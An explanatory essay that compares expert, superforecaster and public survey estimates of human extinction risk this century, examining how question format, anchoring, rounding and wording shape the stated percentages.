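# Are Experts and the Public Right About Catastrophic Risk, or Do Both Overestimate It?

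## What experts and the public say, and what it would mean for them to be right

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity. Researchers discuss several candidates, including nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence that escapes human control. Human extinction is a narrower outcome in which the species ends, and extinction risk is the probability that this happens by a stated date. Existential risk is broader because it also covers futures in which people survive but humanity's prospects collapse for good.

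Humanity has never gone extinct, so nobody can estimate the chance of extinction by counting past cases. Existing estimates are subjective probabilities, which are numbers, usually percentages, that express how strongly a person expects an event. Psychologists and forecasting researchers have recently collected such estimates from specialists and ordinary people, and the typical answer in both groups is around 5% for extinction this century. That is a one-in-twenty chance of everyone dying, so it matters a good deal whether these people have good grounds for their estimates.

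### What members of the public answered

The comparison comes from *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026), which surveyed Americans recruited through Prolific and Chinese participants recruited through Lucid, both online survey platforms. Participants answered with a number between 0% and 100%. In the 2024 survey, they were asked how likely they personally thought it was that humanity would go extinct in the next 100 years, with extinction defined as "such that no human being will ever live anymore". Other rounds used slightly different wording.

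| Participants | Date | Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 185 in the US | July 2022 | next 100 years | 5% | 20.1% |
| 143 in China | February 2023 | this century | 15% | 22.5% |
| US, control group in an experiment with 568 people | March 2023 | this century, with example causes | 12% | 24.1% |
| US, trained group in the same experiment | March 2023 | this century, with example causes | 5% | 15.2% |
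| 251 in the US | March 2024 | next 100 years | 5% | 15.4% |

The Chinese result surprised the researchers, who had expected lower numbers in China because people in collectivist societies may worry less about technology and feel more hopeful about the future. The Chinese median was three times the American one, but a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares how two groups' answers rank when pooled, found no significant difference (p = 0.10). With samples this small, the test could easily miss a real difference, so the result is weak evidence that the two countries agree. Neither sample is nationally representative, and 59 of the 202 Chinese recruits were excluded from the analysis for failing an attention check.

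The public's median and mean estimates differ widely. A few answers of 80% can raise the mean much more than the median, which is the middle answer. In the 2022 American sample, the median was 5% and the mean was 20.1%. Since half the participants answered 5% or less, the other half must have averaged at least about 35%. Roughly a quarter of the sample answered less than 1%. The median alone therefore describes public opinion poorly, because many people think extinction this century very improbable and many others think it quite likely. The public's similarity to the experts also depends on comparing medians, since the American means run from 15% to 24%.

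The 2023 experiment suggests that people's estimates of extinction risk are easily changed. Coleman and colleagues gave one group 10 to 15 minutes of general training in expected value reasoning, which means multiplying the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be. Participants practiced on examples such as whether to prepare for an unlikely but deadly volcanic eruption. The researchers hoped the training would lead people to give extinction a higher priority. It did not, but the median estimate of the risk was 5% in the trained group and 12% in the untrained one. If the comparison with experts had used the untrained group from March 2023, the public's estimate would have been twice the experts'.

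In an earlier survey that the researchers cite, only 3.1% of participants expected extinction within 100 years. This is compatible with the newer finding, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance this century still expects people to outlast the century, and would normally name a later date if asked when extinction will happen.

Coleman and colleagues call their medians "remarkably high" and comparable to the estimates of extinction experts. For the expert estimates, they cite *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a forecasting tournament. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at about one in six. His figure covers permanent collapse as well as extinction and is about three times the American median, so it is a loose match at best. The tournament's estimates are much closer to the medians.

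### The tournament behind the expert figure

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either domain experts, who work on a particular hazard or on extinction risk in general, or superforecasters, who are mostly generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts. Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar's companion piece on the AI questions reverses the two numbers, but it also lists answers from 88 superforecasters to a single question, which is possible only under Williams's count. Of the 80 experts, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate and 15 on long-run risks to humanity in general.

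The tournament required far more work from participants than a survey does. Its 172 questions ranged from technical benchmarks that would resolve within two years to the survival of humanity. Participants went through four stages. They first made forecasts alone, and the organisers encouraged them to write down their reasons. They then joined teams, debated the numbers and wrote a joint document with the best case for the team's median, the case for higher and lower figures, and the points still in dispute. Experts and superforecasters later read and responded to each other's work. Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

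It is hard to reward forecasters for accuracy when the outcome won't be known until 2100, if ever. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, a method that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had described shortly before the tournament in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. In its basic form, the organiser splits proven forecasters into separate teams and asks each team to predict the other's median forecast, which allows scoring within days. If forecasters all expect one another to think hard about the question, each can best predict the others by doing the same and reporting an honest best guess. Karger and his colleagues call this a silver standard, the gold standard being to compare forecasts with events, and want it to earn trust by predicting things that can be checked. Its weakness is that a forecaster who shares everyone else's mistake will score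 well.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert in its forecasting tournament put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a global catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% for experts and 9% for superforecasters. The institute also asked college graduates, mostly from the United Kingdom and the United States, some of the same questions. Their median for extinction by 2100 was 5%, but it fell about a millionfold when the institute asked for odds instead of a percentage and showed examples of very rare events.

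The experts gave 6%, the educated public 5%, and the superforecasters, who had the best forecasting records, 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025), the journal article on the tournament, found that four months of discussion did little to close the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

The experts and Coleman's participants were answering similar questions. The tournament counted a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction, which includes some outcomes where a few people survive. It also covered only the 78 years to 2100, while the American surveys covered 100 years. If the experts' yearly risk stayed constant, their 6% would become about 7.6% over a century. The experts' 6% and the participants' 5% are still roughly comparable, but these differences are a reason to put no weight on the one-point gap.

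The experts' median forecasts of 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction seem to imply that nearly a third of the catastrophes they foresee end in extinction, although medians from separate questions need not fit together exactly. For the superforecasters, the share is about a ninth. The superforecasters think a catastrophe is less likely than the experts do, and they also think humanity is more likely to survive one. The claim that a catastrophe would lead to extinction needs its own support, so an expert can be right about the risk of catastrophe and wrong about the risk of extinction.

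### What counts as a right answer

An estimate of catastrophic risk is accurate when it is close to the probability that the best available evidence and methods would support. The outcome alone cannot show whether a 5% estimate of extinction was right, because the estimate allows for both extinction and survival. Because evidence changes, an estimate from the summer of 2022 could fit what people knew at the time and still need revision now.

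An estimate is warranted when the person holds it for reasons that make it likely to be accurate, whether or not the event occurs. Suppose two people both put the risk of a catastrophe at 5%. One has worked through how a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might start, how many people it would kill and whether the survivors could recover, and has put numbers on each step. The other wanted a figure that sounded small without sounding dismissive. If the best evidence supports about 5%, both estimates are accurate, but only the first is warranted. An estimate can also be warranted but inaccurate, as when a careful analyst relies on data with a flaw she had no reason to suspect.

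Whether an estimate is right for good reasons or by luck matters in practice. A forecaster who has reasons for an estimate can revise it as facts come in, and a critic can point to the step that fails. A lucky guess gives no guidance on what to do when a treaty lapses or a new vaccine arrives. Median survey answers can at best suggest that a group is accurate. Showing that its estimates are justified requires examining how its members reached them, and Williams reports that the institute collected no reasons from the college graduates.

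Calibration is the property that forecasting researchers can measure most directly. If a person is calibrated, then, for example, about 5% of the events they give a 5% chance will happen, or around ten out of 200. Calibration can only be measured over a set of forecasts. Human extinction would be a single event, so any claim that someone is calibrated about it has to rely on their record of forecasting other events, most of them smaller, nearer and better understood. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues themselves acknowledge limits on how well even skilled forecasters can predict rare or unprecedented events.

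If people are still here in 2126, their survival will be only weak evidence against a forecast that gave extinction a 5% chance. Survival had a 95% chance under that forecast and a 99.9% chance under a rival forecast of 0.1%. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other, is 0.999 divided by 0.95, or about 1.05 in the rival's favour. An observer who started with even odds between the two forecasts would end at roughly 51 to 49. At that rate, it would take about sixty centuries in a row without extinction to reach odds of 20 to 1 against the 5% forecast. Extinction would be much stronger evidence, favouring the 5% forecast by 50 to 1, but no one would be alive to observe it.

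Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock describe the same difficulty as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Researchers can precisely score a forecast about next year, but it may have little to do with extinction. Forecasts that bear on extinction take decades to resolve, and by then a warning is much less useful.

It also helps to turn the figure into a yearly chance. Let p be the chance of extinction in any one year, and suppose that it stays the same throughout. The chance of surviving 100 years is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself 100 times, and setting this equal to 0.95 gives

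p = 1 − 0.95^(1/100) ≈ 0.000513,

or about 1 in 1,950. Put this way, the estimate looks less dramatic, and it becomes clearer why nobody could confirm or dismiss it from ordinary experience. A risk of this size would leave no trace in most lifetimes.

The constant rate is a simplification, and another question in the tournament helps check whether people think that way. Williams reports that the median predicted year of human extinction was 2500 for the college graduates, 6261 for the experts and 15,000 for the superforecasters. If the experts' 6% by 2100 reflected a steady yearly risk, the chance of extinction would reach 50% around the year 2900. Their median answer was more than three thousand years later, so they seem to think this century is unusually dangerous and that later ones will be safer if humanity survives it. At a steady rate, the graduates' 5% would reach 50% near the year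 3075, but they named a date almost six centuries earlier. Perhaps they expect the danger to grow, or perhaps they answered each question separately. Either way, the two groups gave almost the same percentage for this century but appear to mean different things by it.

### Three hypotheses

Let "roughly right" mean within a factor of three of 5%, which is a band from about 1.7% to 15%. Any such cut is arbitrary, but this one is wide enough to forgive the vagueness of the surveys and narrow enough to exclude the superforecasters' 1%. The Chinese median sits on its upper edge. There are then three hypotheses about the shared estimate:

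- **Both groups are roughly right.** The best evidence supports a figure inside the band.
- **Both groups are too high.** The best evidence supports less than about 1.7%, and possibly far less.
- **Both groups are too low.** The best evidence supports more than 15%.

A risk estimate can be too low or too high, and which error could be larger depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. As a ratio, an estimate of 5% can be too low by at most a factor of twenty, because no probability exceeds 100%, but it can be too high by a factor of a thousand or a million. In percentage points, the same estimate can be too high by at most five points but too low by dozens. If the true risk were 30%, an estimate of 5% would be a grave error for anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention. The possibility of such an underestimate gets less discussion than the possibility that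 people are exaggerating.

Similar median estimates from experts and the public don't show whether those estimates are about right, too high or too low. If both groups have examined the hazards and understood them, their estimates should be similar and about right. But the groups might also agree because the public picked up the experts' mistaken alarm from the news, or for unrelated reasons, such as the public favoring small round percentages and the expert profession attracting people who were already worried. In either case, the shared estimate could be far too high. It could be too low if everyone takes comfort in the fact that humanity has always survived so far, or if specialists and laypeople alike fail to imagine hazards that don't exist yet.

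Other evidence might help show whether the experts and the public are right. It matters whether people who write 5% mean one in twenty, whether the groups still agree once we consider the superforecasters and the spread of individual answers, and whether either group reached its estimate independently of the other. Their records on risks that can be scored are also relevant, though perhaps less than one would hope. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of the first 38 questions to resolve, found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-range questions and beliefs about long-run risk. Past disasters and humanity's long survival put some limits on estimates of natural risks. For man-made risks, much depends on the reasoning behind each estimate and on whether there are signs to watch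 for that would be more likely under one hypothesis than under the others.

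## What the stated percentages measure

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same college graduates twice about the chance of extinction by 2100, and their estimates were far lower the second time. In the first survey they typed percentages. They gave extinction a 5% chance, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. In the second, the institute first showed them ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), lightning killing a person over a lifetime (about 1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in X in the phrase "1-in-X chance" for each risk. Their medians were now 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

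The first median, 5% (1 in 20), was 750,000 times as high as the second. For AI, the ratio was 600,000. The examples gave no information about weapons, viruses or computers that could justify such a change, so at least one set of answers poorly reflects what the participants believed.

The ratio between two of the estimates did stay similar. Extinction from AI was two fifths as likely as extinction from any cause in the first set of medians, and half as likely in the second. People may have a fairly steady sense of which dangers are bigger than others, even if they have very little sense of how big any of them is.

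### Whether the lower answer is the better one

The second answer also has problems, even though participants gave it after seeing what small probabilities look like. A 1-in-15-million chance of extinction over the 78 years to 2100 equals, at a constant rate, one extinction every 1.2 billion years, which is longer than animals have existed. Even someone who thought nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and AI were perfectly safe would probably find that probability too low, given the risk from asteroids and volcanoes.

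The follow-up also gave participants both a new answer format and a set of mostly unfamiliar examples, and either could have produced the drop. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director explains that his team went back to the same people. The team did not randomly assign participants to answer formats. Being asked again, with extra help, may itself suggest to people that their first answer was wrong.

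Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen, even when it has little to do with the question. The second set of medians looks anchored. The median for extinction is within a factor of two of the president example, and the median for AI is within a factor of three. Karger's team tested this by asking the public again without the rarest examples, and several people picked the lowest number still on the list. Karger suggests that these people may be badly miscalibrated, or that they may be using the bottom of whatever scale they are given to say that the risk is very low. If the second reading is right, we can learn hardly anything about the size of the risk from their answers.

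The "1 in X" format can also distort answers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may take a larger denominator for a larger risk, so that 1 in 700 looks more likely than 1 in 500. A participant who makes this mistake will enter a large X to indicate a high risk, and the survey will record a very low probability. The format also offers few options for high probabilities. With whole numbers, the only answers above 1 in 3 are 1 in 2 and 1 in 1, so a participant cannot report a 70% chance. If the true risk were high, this question would therefore be a poor way to identify participants who recognized it.

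Some older results suggest that the odds format isn't needed to get tiny answers. In 2017, Spencer Greenberg ran several surveys on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, in which people chose the chance of extinction within 50 years from a list of options. Six of the eighteen options were below 1%. According to *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a write-up of a similar survey from 2018, two of Greenberg's samples had identical wording and more than 200 people each. One had a median of 1% and the other a median of 0.00001%, or 1 in 10 million. (Elsewhere the write-up gives the bottom of his range as 0.0001%.)

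Split opinion could explain such a wide difference between two samples answering the same question. Suppose that nearly half of the public picks a minuscule number, nearly half picks 1% or more, and few people choose anything in between. A few people's answers can then move the median from one group's range to the other's. The means of Greenberg's surveys varied much less, from 11% to 18%. The institute's follow-up may have had a similar effect by moving some people from one group to the other, which would be a smaller change than everyone cutting their estimate by a factor of 750,000.

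### How to separate the format from the examples

An experiment could settle much of this by randomly assigning new participants to four groups. Two groups would type percentages and two would complete "1 in X". In each pair, only one group would first see examples of rare events with their probabilities. The percentage group that sees examples would see them as percentages, with lightning at about 0.0003%.

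| Answer format | Examples | Median if the format caused the drop | Median if the examples caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | none | about 5% | about 5% |
| Percentage | rare events | about 5% | far below 1% |
| 1 in X | none | far below 1% | about 5% |
| 1 in X | rare events | far below 1% | far below 1% |

If both matter, the two middle groups' answers should fall between the extremes. A fifth group could complete "1 in X" after seeing only ordinary events, such as rolling a five with a die. If its answers rose back toward 5%, anchoring would be the likely cause.

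Such an experiment would show what changes people's answers. To learn which answers are most accurate, researchers would also need to ask each group about rare events with known frequencies. In the interview, Karger asks Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the United States dies of a bee or wasp sting. She first guesses less than 1 in a million. After he tells her the figure for lightning, she raises her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to his answer of 1 in 50,000. One guess can't establish a general pattern, but it shows that an example of a rare event can raise an estimate as well as lower it, and can make it more accurate.

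Karger says that his colleague Pavel Atanasov is leading a large experiment of this kind. In September 2024 it had forecasts from a few hundred people, and some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others, but Karger did not yet know whether the pattern would hold. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better ways of asking about low probabilities as one of five topics for future research.

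### How a small belief can become a 5% answer

People who rarely work with probabilities may use numbers much as they use words. Karger recalls a podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it causes extinction at around 15%. The number makes little sense as a description of optimism, but it works well enough as a way to say "probably not". An answer of 1% or 5% could likewise mean "very unlikely, though I won't rule it out".

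In the 2018 survey, 395 Americans typed their own percentages for the chance of extinction within 100 years. Only 4% typed a number between 0 and 1, where a very small estimate would fall, while 20% typed 0 and 12% typed 1. The median was 5%, the same as in the institute's first survey and in two of the American samples that Coleman and colleagues collected. Many people who typed 0 presumably rounded down, so rounding hides some people's concern as well as exaggerating others'.

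Careless answers have a more predictable effect. Someone who believes the risk is 0.1% can err downward by at most a tenth of a percentage point, but can err upward by almost a hundred points. Random errors therefore don't cancel out near zero. Suppose 90% of a sample believe that the risk is 0.1% and report it faithfully, while 10% pick a number at random between 0 and 100. The random answers average 50%, so the sample mean is

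0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.09%.

If 90 of every 100 people answer 0.1% and the other 10 answer at random, the average rises to 5%, but the median stays at 0.1%. If the sincere answers varied, the median would move slightly, to about the 56th percentile of the sincere group, because almost all the random answers would lie above it. This is a good reason to prefer medians, although rounding can still distort them.

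To see why, suppose that among 100 such people, the 90 sincere ones round their answers the way survey respondents do. Twenty type 0, 25 type 1, and 45 type 5 because it seems the natural number for a small chance. The other ten still answer at random. Only about 45 people are now at 1% or below, so the median is 5%. The mean is 7.5%, although 90 of the 100 people believe that the risk is 0.1%.

Some survey respondents answer carelessly. In the survey behind *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, some of the 300 American participants from Prolific gave contradictory answers. People also use 50% to mean that they don't know. *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) reviews interviews in which respondents thought aloud and said "fifty-fifty" to express uncertainty. People who answer 50% are also more likely than others to explain that they have no idea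 or that nobody can know the chances. In the 2018 extinction survey, 13% of participants put the 100-year risk at 50% or more, and some of them may have meant that they didn't know.

Bruine de Bruin and Carman tested a partial remedy on 5,366 Dutch adults, whom they randomly assigned to type a number, click on a line running from 0% to 100%, or click on a line that then magnified the area around the click. The questions were about health, such as the chance of catching flu or dying within ten years. Both lines led to fewer answers of exactly 0%, 50% and 100%, especially among people with low numeracy scores. An earlier scale magnified the range from 0% to 1% from the start, which critics said pushed people toward low answers. Showing the magnified range only to people who have already answered between 0% and 1% avoids that problem. In an earlier study that Bruine de Bruin and Carman cite,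 this procedure also made answers better predictors of people's attitudes and behaviour.

### Reasons to take the percentages seriously

Random answers cannot explain the whole result. In the 2018 survey, 64% of participants typed more than 1% for the next 100 years. If all of these participants had picked their numbers at random, the mean would have been about 32%, but it was 16%. Most of them must have chosen fairly low numbers on purpose. Some evidence suggests that they meant more than "unlikely" by these numbers.

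The participants' median estimates rose sensibly with time, from 1% for 50 years to 5% for 100 years and 20% for 500 years. At a constant yearly risk, 5% per century implies 2.5% over 50 years and 22.6% over 500. The 50-year median is lower than this, but the 500-year median is close. However, every participant answered all three questions, so they could have scaled one guess to get the others without having any idea of the right level.

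Percentages can also be informative in other areas. In a long-running American survey of older adults that Bruine de Bruin and Carman discuss, the average chance that people gave of surviving to later ages was close to the life-table figures, and individual answers helped predict who lived. Those respondents knew about their own health, smoking and families, but nobody has comparable experience of human extinction. In the 2018 survey, 49 people volunteered in their comments that they rarely or never thought about it, yet the median confidence in the 100-year estimate was 65 out of 100, and the most common answer was complete certainty.

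People's priorities are weak evidence of what their stated percentages mean, because they depend on how researchers ask about them. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans to rank eight issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The respondents probably hadn't pictured a one-in-twenty chance of everyone dying when they ranked it below law and order. In another sample, the median participant said that extinction would have to be 30% likely to deserve the very highest priority, and 71% gave a threshold higher than their own estimate of the risk. Yet when a question mentioned no competing issue, 63% of that same sample agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority.

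### Lists, deadlines and training

Questions about extinction often name some ways it might happen. This tends to raise the estimate, because people think of dangers they would otherwise have overlooked. Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed in *Support Theory* that people judge the probability of descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, so a more detailed description seems more probable even when it covers exactly the same event. For the same reason, people who estimate the parts of a risk separately often give numbers that add up to more than their estimate of the whole.

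Coleman and colleagues' surveys fit this pattern. Americans who saw no list of causes gave a median of 5% in both July 2022 and March 2024. The untrained group in March 2023 gave a median of 12% to a question that listed nuclear war, asteroids, advanced AI and engineered pandemics. This comparison is only suggestive, because the surveys also differed in date and in their other questions. Coleman and colleagues call for a direct comparison of general and concrete wordings.

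Surveys on single causes show the same problem on a larger scale. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes its earlier survey in which Americans estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. This median is three times the usual American median for extinction from all causes, and more than seven times what the institute's college graduates gave for AI. Extinction from AI can't be more likely than extinction from all causes, so these surveys can't all be measuring the same stable belief.

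Asking people when they expect extinction also gives different results from asking how likely it is. The earlier finding that only 3.1% of people expect extinction within 100 years is consistent with a median estimate of 5%, but less consistent with the high estimates. Anyone who thinks extinction within 100 years is more likely than not should name a time frame of 100 years or less. In the 2018 survey, 13% put the chance at 50% or more, about four times the share one would expect from the time-frame answers.

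In a survey of 2,073 people in four English-speaking countries, Randle and Eckersley found that 24% put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 50% or more. The lowest available answer was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", and 2 in 10 was labelled "Slight possibility". A participant who thought the risk was slight and chose an answer by its label would have reported 20%.

Training also changes answers. Coleman and colleagues found that their short course in expected value reasoning more than halved the median. The course taught participants to estimate how likely an event is, then how bad it would be, and then to multiply the two. One plausible explanation is that untrained people give extinction a higher probability because it horrifies them, and that practice at judging probability and severity separately reduced this effect. The volcano example may also have acted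 as a low anchor.

Exclusions could also have contributed to the effect. The researchers excluded 37 of 605 recruits for failing checks or not finishing, and because the training included its own comprehension checks, it may have removed careless people from the trained group only. This probably explains little of the effect. If the two groups started out equal in size and all 37 exclusions came from the trained one, the excluded people's answers would have had to average nearly 90% to account for the nine-percentage-point gap between the groups' means.

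The trained group still gave a median of 5%, even though the course had just taught them that unlikely risks can deserve attention. They could have typed 0.01 in the percentage box. Either they meant something near 5%, or their habit of answering in whole percentages persisted after 15 minutes of practice with probabilities.

### Whether experts have the same problem

All of this matters most for the experts' 6%, because it carries more authority than the public's 5%. When a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether the high expert estimates resulted from anchoring, an employee replied, in a personal capacity, that the format had probably affected tournament participants less than the public, reasoning that the experts mostly held considered views already and that superforecasters are more fluent in probability.

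The superforecasters also typed percentages, and their median for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or 1 in a million. The format didn't stop them from using very small numbers when they thought the risk was very small, so their 1% for extinction from any cause by 2100 is harder to dismiss as the bottom of a scale.

The argument about settled views is weaker. An expert's view may be settled because the expert has quoted the same percentage for years, and that percentage may have begun as a rough guess in a format that encourages round numbers. The tournament's briefing material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. Experts who saw that list may have stayed near those estimates, and such anchoring would pull down the answer of someone inclined toward 30% as much as it would pull up the answer of someone inclined toward 0.1%.

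The best evidence on experts comes from surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned researchers one of three versions of a question about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The first version asked how likely future AI advances were to cause this outcome, and the median answer was 5%. The second asked how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause it, and the median was 10%. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the second median should have been no higher than the first, but it was twice as high. Naming a mechanism seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine, much as a list of causes does for the public.

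The third version repeated the first but limited it to the next 100 years. The median answer was again 5%. Perhaps the researchers think any such disaster would come within a century. Or perhaps many people answer 5% when a question describes something terrible and unlikely, whatever the time limit.

Conditions in a question's wording can greatly change the answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. After the event, their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. The audience had chosen to attend and had just heard the case for alarm. The question also asked about "unimpeded" AI development, whereas a forecast of what will actually happen has to allow for the chance that governments or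 companies intervene. A person could consistently give a probability of 70% if development is unimpeded and 10% for what will actually happen.

In the AI Impacts surveys, changing the wording doubled the researchers' median. For the college graduates, the new format and examples together changed the median by a factor of 750,000. When Karger gave his interview in September 2024, nobody at the institute had yet tried the odds question on experts or superforecasters, so the effect on them could be anywhere in that range. Even a small effect would matter. If experts meant a quarter of the number they gave, their median would be 1.5%, close to the superforecasters' figure and below the band around 5% that counts as roughly right. If they meant three times the number they gave, it would be 18%, and the public's 5% would no longer seem to agree with the experts' estimate.

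## Whether the two groups really agree

Even if everyone in these surveys meant exactly the number they gave, similar medians would not show that experts and the public agree. A median does not depend on how far the other answers lie from it. In a panel of 101 people, 50 might put the risk of extinction at 0.001%, one at 5%, and 50 at 40%. The median would be 5%. A second panel whose members all answered between 4% and 6% could have the same median, even though only one member of the first panel gave an answer in that range.

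### How far apart the forecasters are

The forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament resemble the first panel, but many also gave answers in between. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, pooled the experts' and superforecasters' answers, converted them to yearly risks and excluded answers of exactly zero. For extinction from any cause, the middle 90% of the remaining answers ran from about 1 in 8 million to 0.857% a year, or from about 1 in 100,000 to 49% over the 78 years to 2100. For extinction caused by AI, the middle 90% ran from about 1 in a million to 37% over the same period, with a median of about 1%.

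Seven of the 163 forecasters who answered the AI question gave a probability of exactly zero, and six of them were superforecasters. Grilo supposes that all seven meant a very small number, since nobody can be completely certain that humanity will survive.

Summarizing these answers in a single number gives very different results depending on the average used. For AI, the arithmetic mean of the yearly risks is 0.12%, about 22 times the geometric mean of 0.0055%. The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest answers. The geometric mean depends on ratios, so an estimate of 0.01% lowers it from 1% by the same factor as an estimate of 100% raises it. The median, at 0.013%, is a poor basis for a decision that depends on whether the most worried people are right.

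Members of each specialist group also disagree with one another. Among 88 superforecasters, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, but the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Of the 29 AI experts, two gave far lower estimates than the rest, whose answers ranged from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. The 15 people who study existential risk in general agreed most closely, but their estimates still differed by a factor of ten or more.

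The tournament's confidence intervals show how much a group's median would probably move if the Forecasting Research Institute recruited similar people again, not how much the group's members agree. In the discussion under the institute's announcement, one reader remarked that the intervals for total extinction risk looked narrow, with the upper end for superforecasters only twice the lower end. Another replied that these intervals concern the group's median. A median can be very stable even when members disagree wildly, especially if many of them round to the same few numbers.

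### The gap depends on the date and the outcome

The institute's surveys asked about extinction caused by AI by three different dates. The medians were:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| College graduates | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The graduates and the AI experts give similar estimates for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the experts' median is 20 times the graduates'. A researcher who had asked only about 2030 would have reported that the public is far less concerned than the experts. The gap between AI experts and superforecasters is also smaller for later dates, falling from a factor of 200 for 2030 to a factor of 8 for 2100. Researchers usually ask about extinction over the whole century, so their surveys probably make the groups look more alike than they are.

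The gap between the two groups also depends on how severe the outcome is. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, used the tournament's forecasts to work out whether faster science is worth the danger of engineered pandemics. The experts' median chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity by 2100 was 10.25%, and the superforecasters' was 4%. From the two groups' forecasts, Clancy derived a yearly risk of human extinction during a future period in which such pathogens are easier to make, which was about 0.023% for the experts and 0.00016% for the superforecasters. The groups therefore differ by a factor of about 2.5 on a pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity and by more than 140 on extinction, although the second ratio depends on Clancy's model.

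### AI experts and the public

In other surveys, experts and the public answered the same questions about AI, and the public gave higher estimates. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 120 AI experts and 396 registered US voters. The experts had published at one of the three leading machine-learning conferences in the previous three years. Participants rated how likely advanced AI was to cause each of 18 scenarios "in the next decade or two" and how large the impact would be. The scenarios ranged from privacy loss to human extinction, and participants rated likelihood on a slider from 0% to 100%.

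The voters gave higher ratings than the experts for both likelihood (β = 0.306, standard error 0.040) and impact (β = 0.649, standard error 0.033). For the likelihood of the existential scenarios, the difference was β = 0.656 (standard error 0.171). These coefficients come from a beta regression, a model for answers between 0 and 1. Such models normally work in log-odds, and on that scale 0.656 means that the voters' odds were nearly twice the experts'. If the experts' average for a scenario were 5%, the voters' would be about 9%.

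The existential category also included an AI-run dystopia and the collapse of civilisation, so the coefficient doesn't estimate the gap on extinction alone. The model compares averages, which a few very high answers can pull up. The slider also moved in steps of 1%, so an expert who believed a risk was 0.1% had to answer either 0% or 1%, which is ten times too high. Still, the two groups ranked the dangers similarly. Both thought the existential scenarios were much less likely than the economic and ethical ones, and much worse if they happened.

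Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't claim to know which group is closer to the truth. Vivid scenarios such as terrorism may alarm the voters, and the experts may be complacent, since people who build a technology have reasons to play down the harm it could do.

A German survey separates probability from worry more clearly. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,100 members of the German public. Participants rated statements about what AI will do within ten years, using separate six-step scales for how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad. Brauner and colleagues rescaled the answers to run from −100% to +100%. On this scale 0% is the midpoint, so the figures aren't probabilities.

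Experts rated the likelihood that AI destroys humanity at −76.0% on average, and the public rated it at −19.8%, a gap of 56 points. On the original scale, the public's average is at the third step from the bottom, just on the unlikely side of the middle, while the experts' is between the lowest two. The gap in perceived risk was only 12 points (30.7% for the experts and 42.3% for the public). The difference between the groups is therefore much larger when people are asked how likely the disaster is than when they are asked how threatened they feel.

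Experts gave higher likelihoods than the public on average across all 71 statements (25.2% against 12.7%), so the public's higher rating for humanity's destruction doesn't come from a general tendency to rate things as likely. The public was also more inclined to expect loneliness and loss of control, while experts were more inclined to expect better health. However, only about 25 experts rated the statement about humanity's destruction, because each participant rated a random 15 of the 71 statements.

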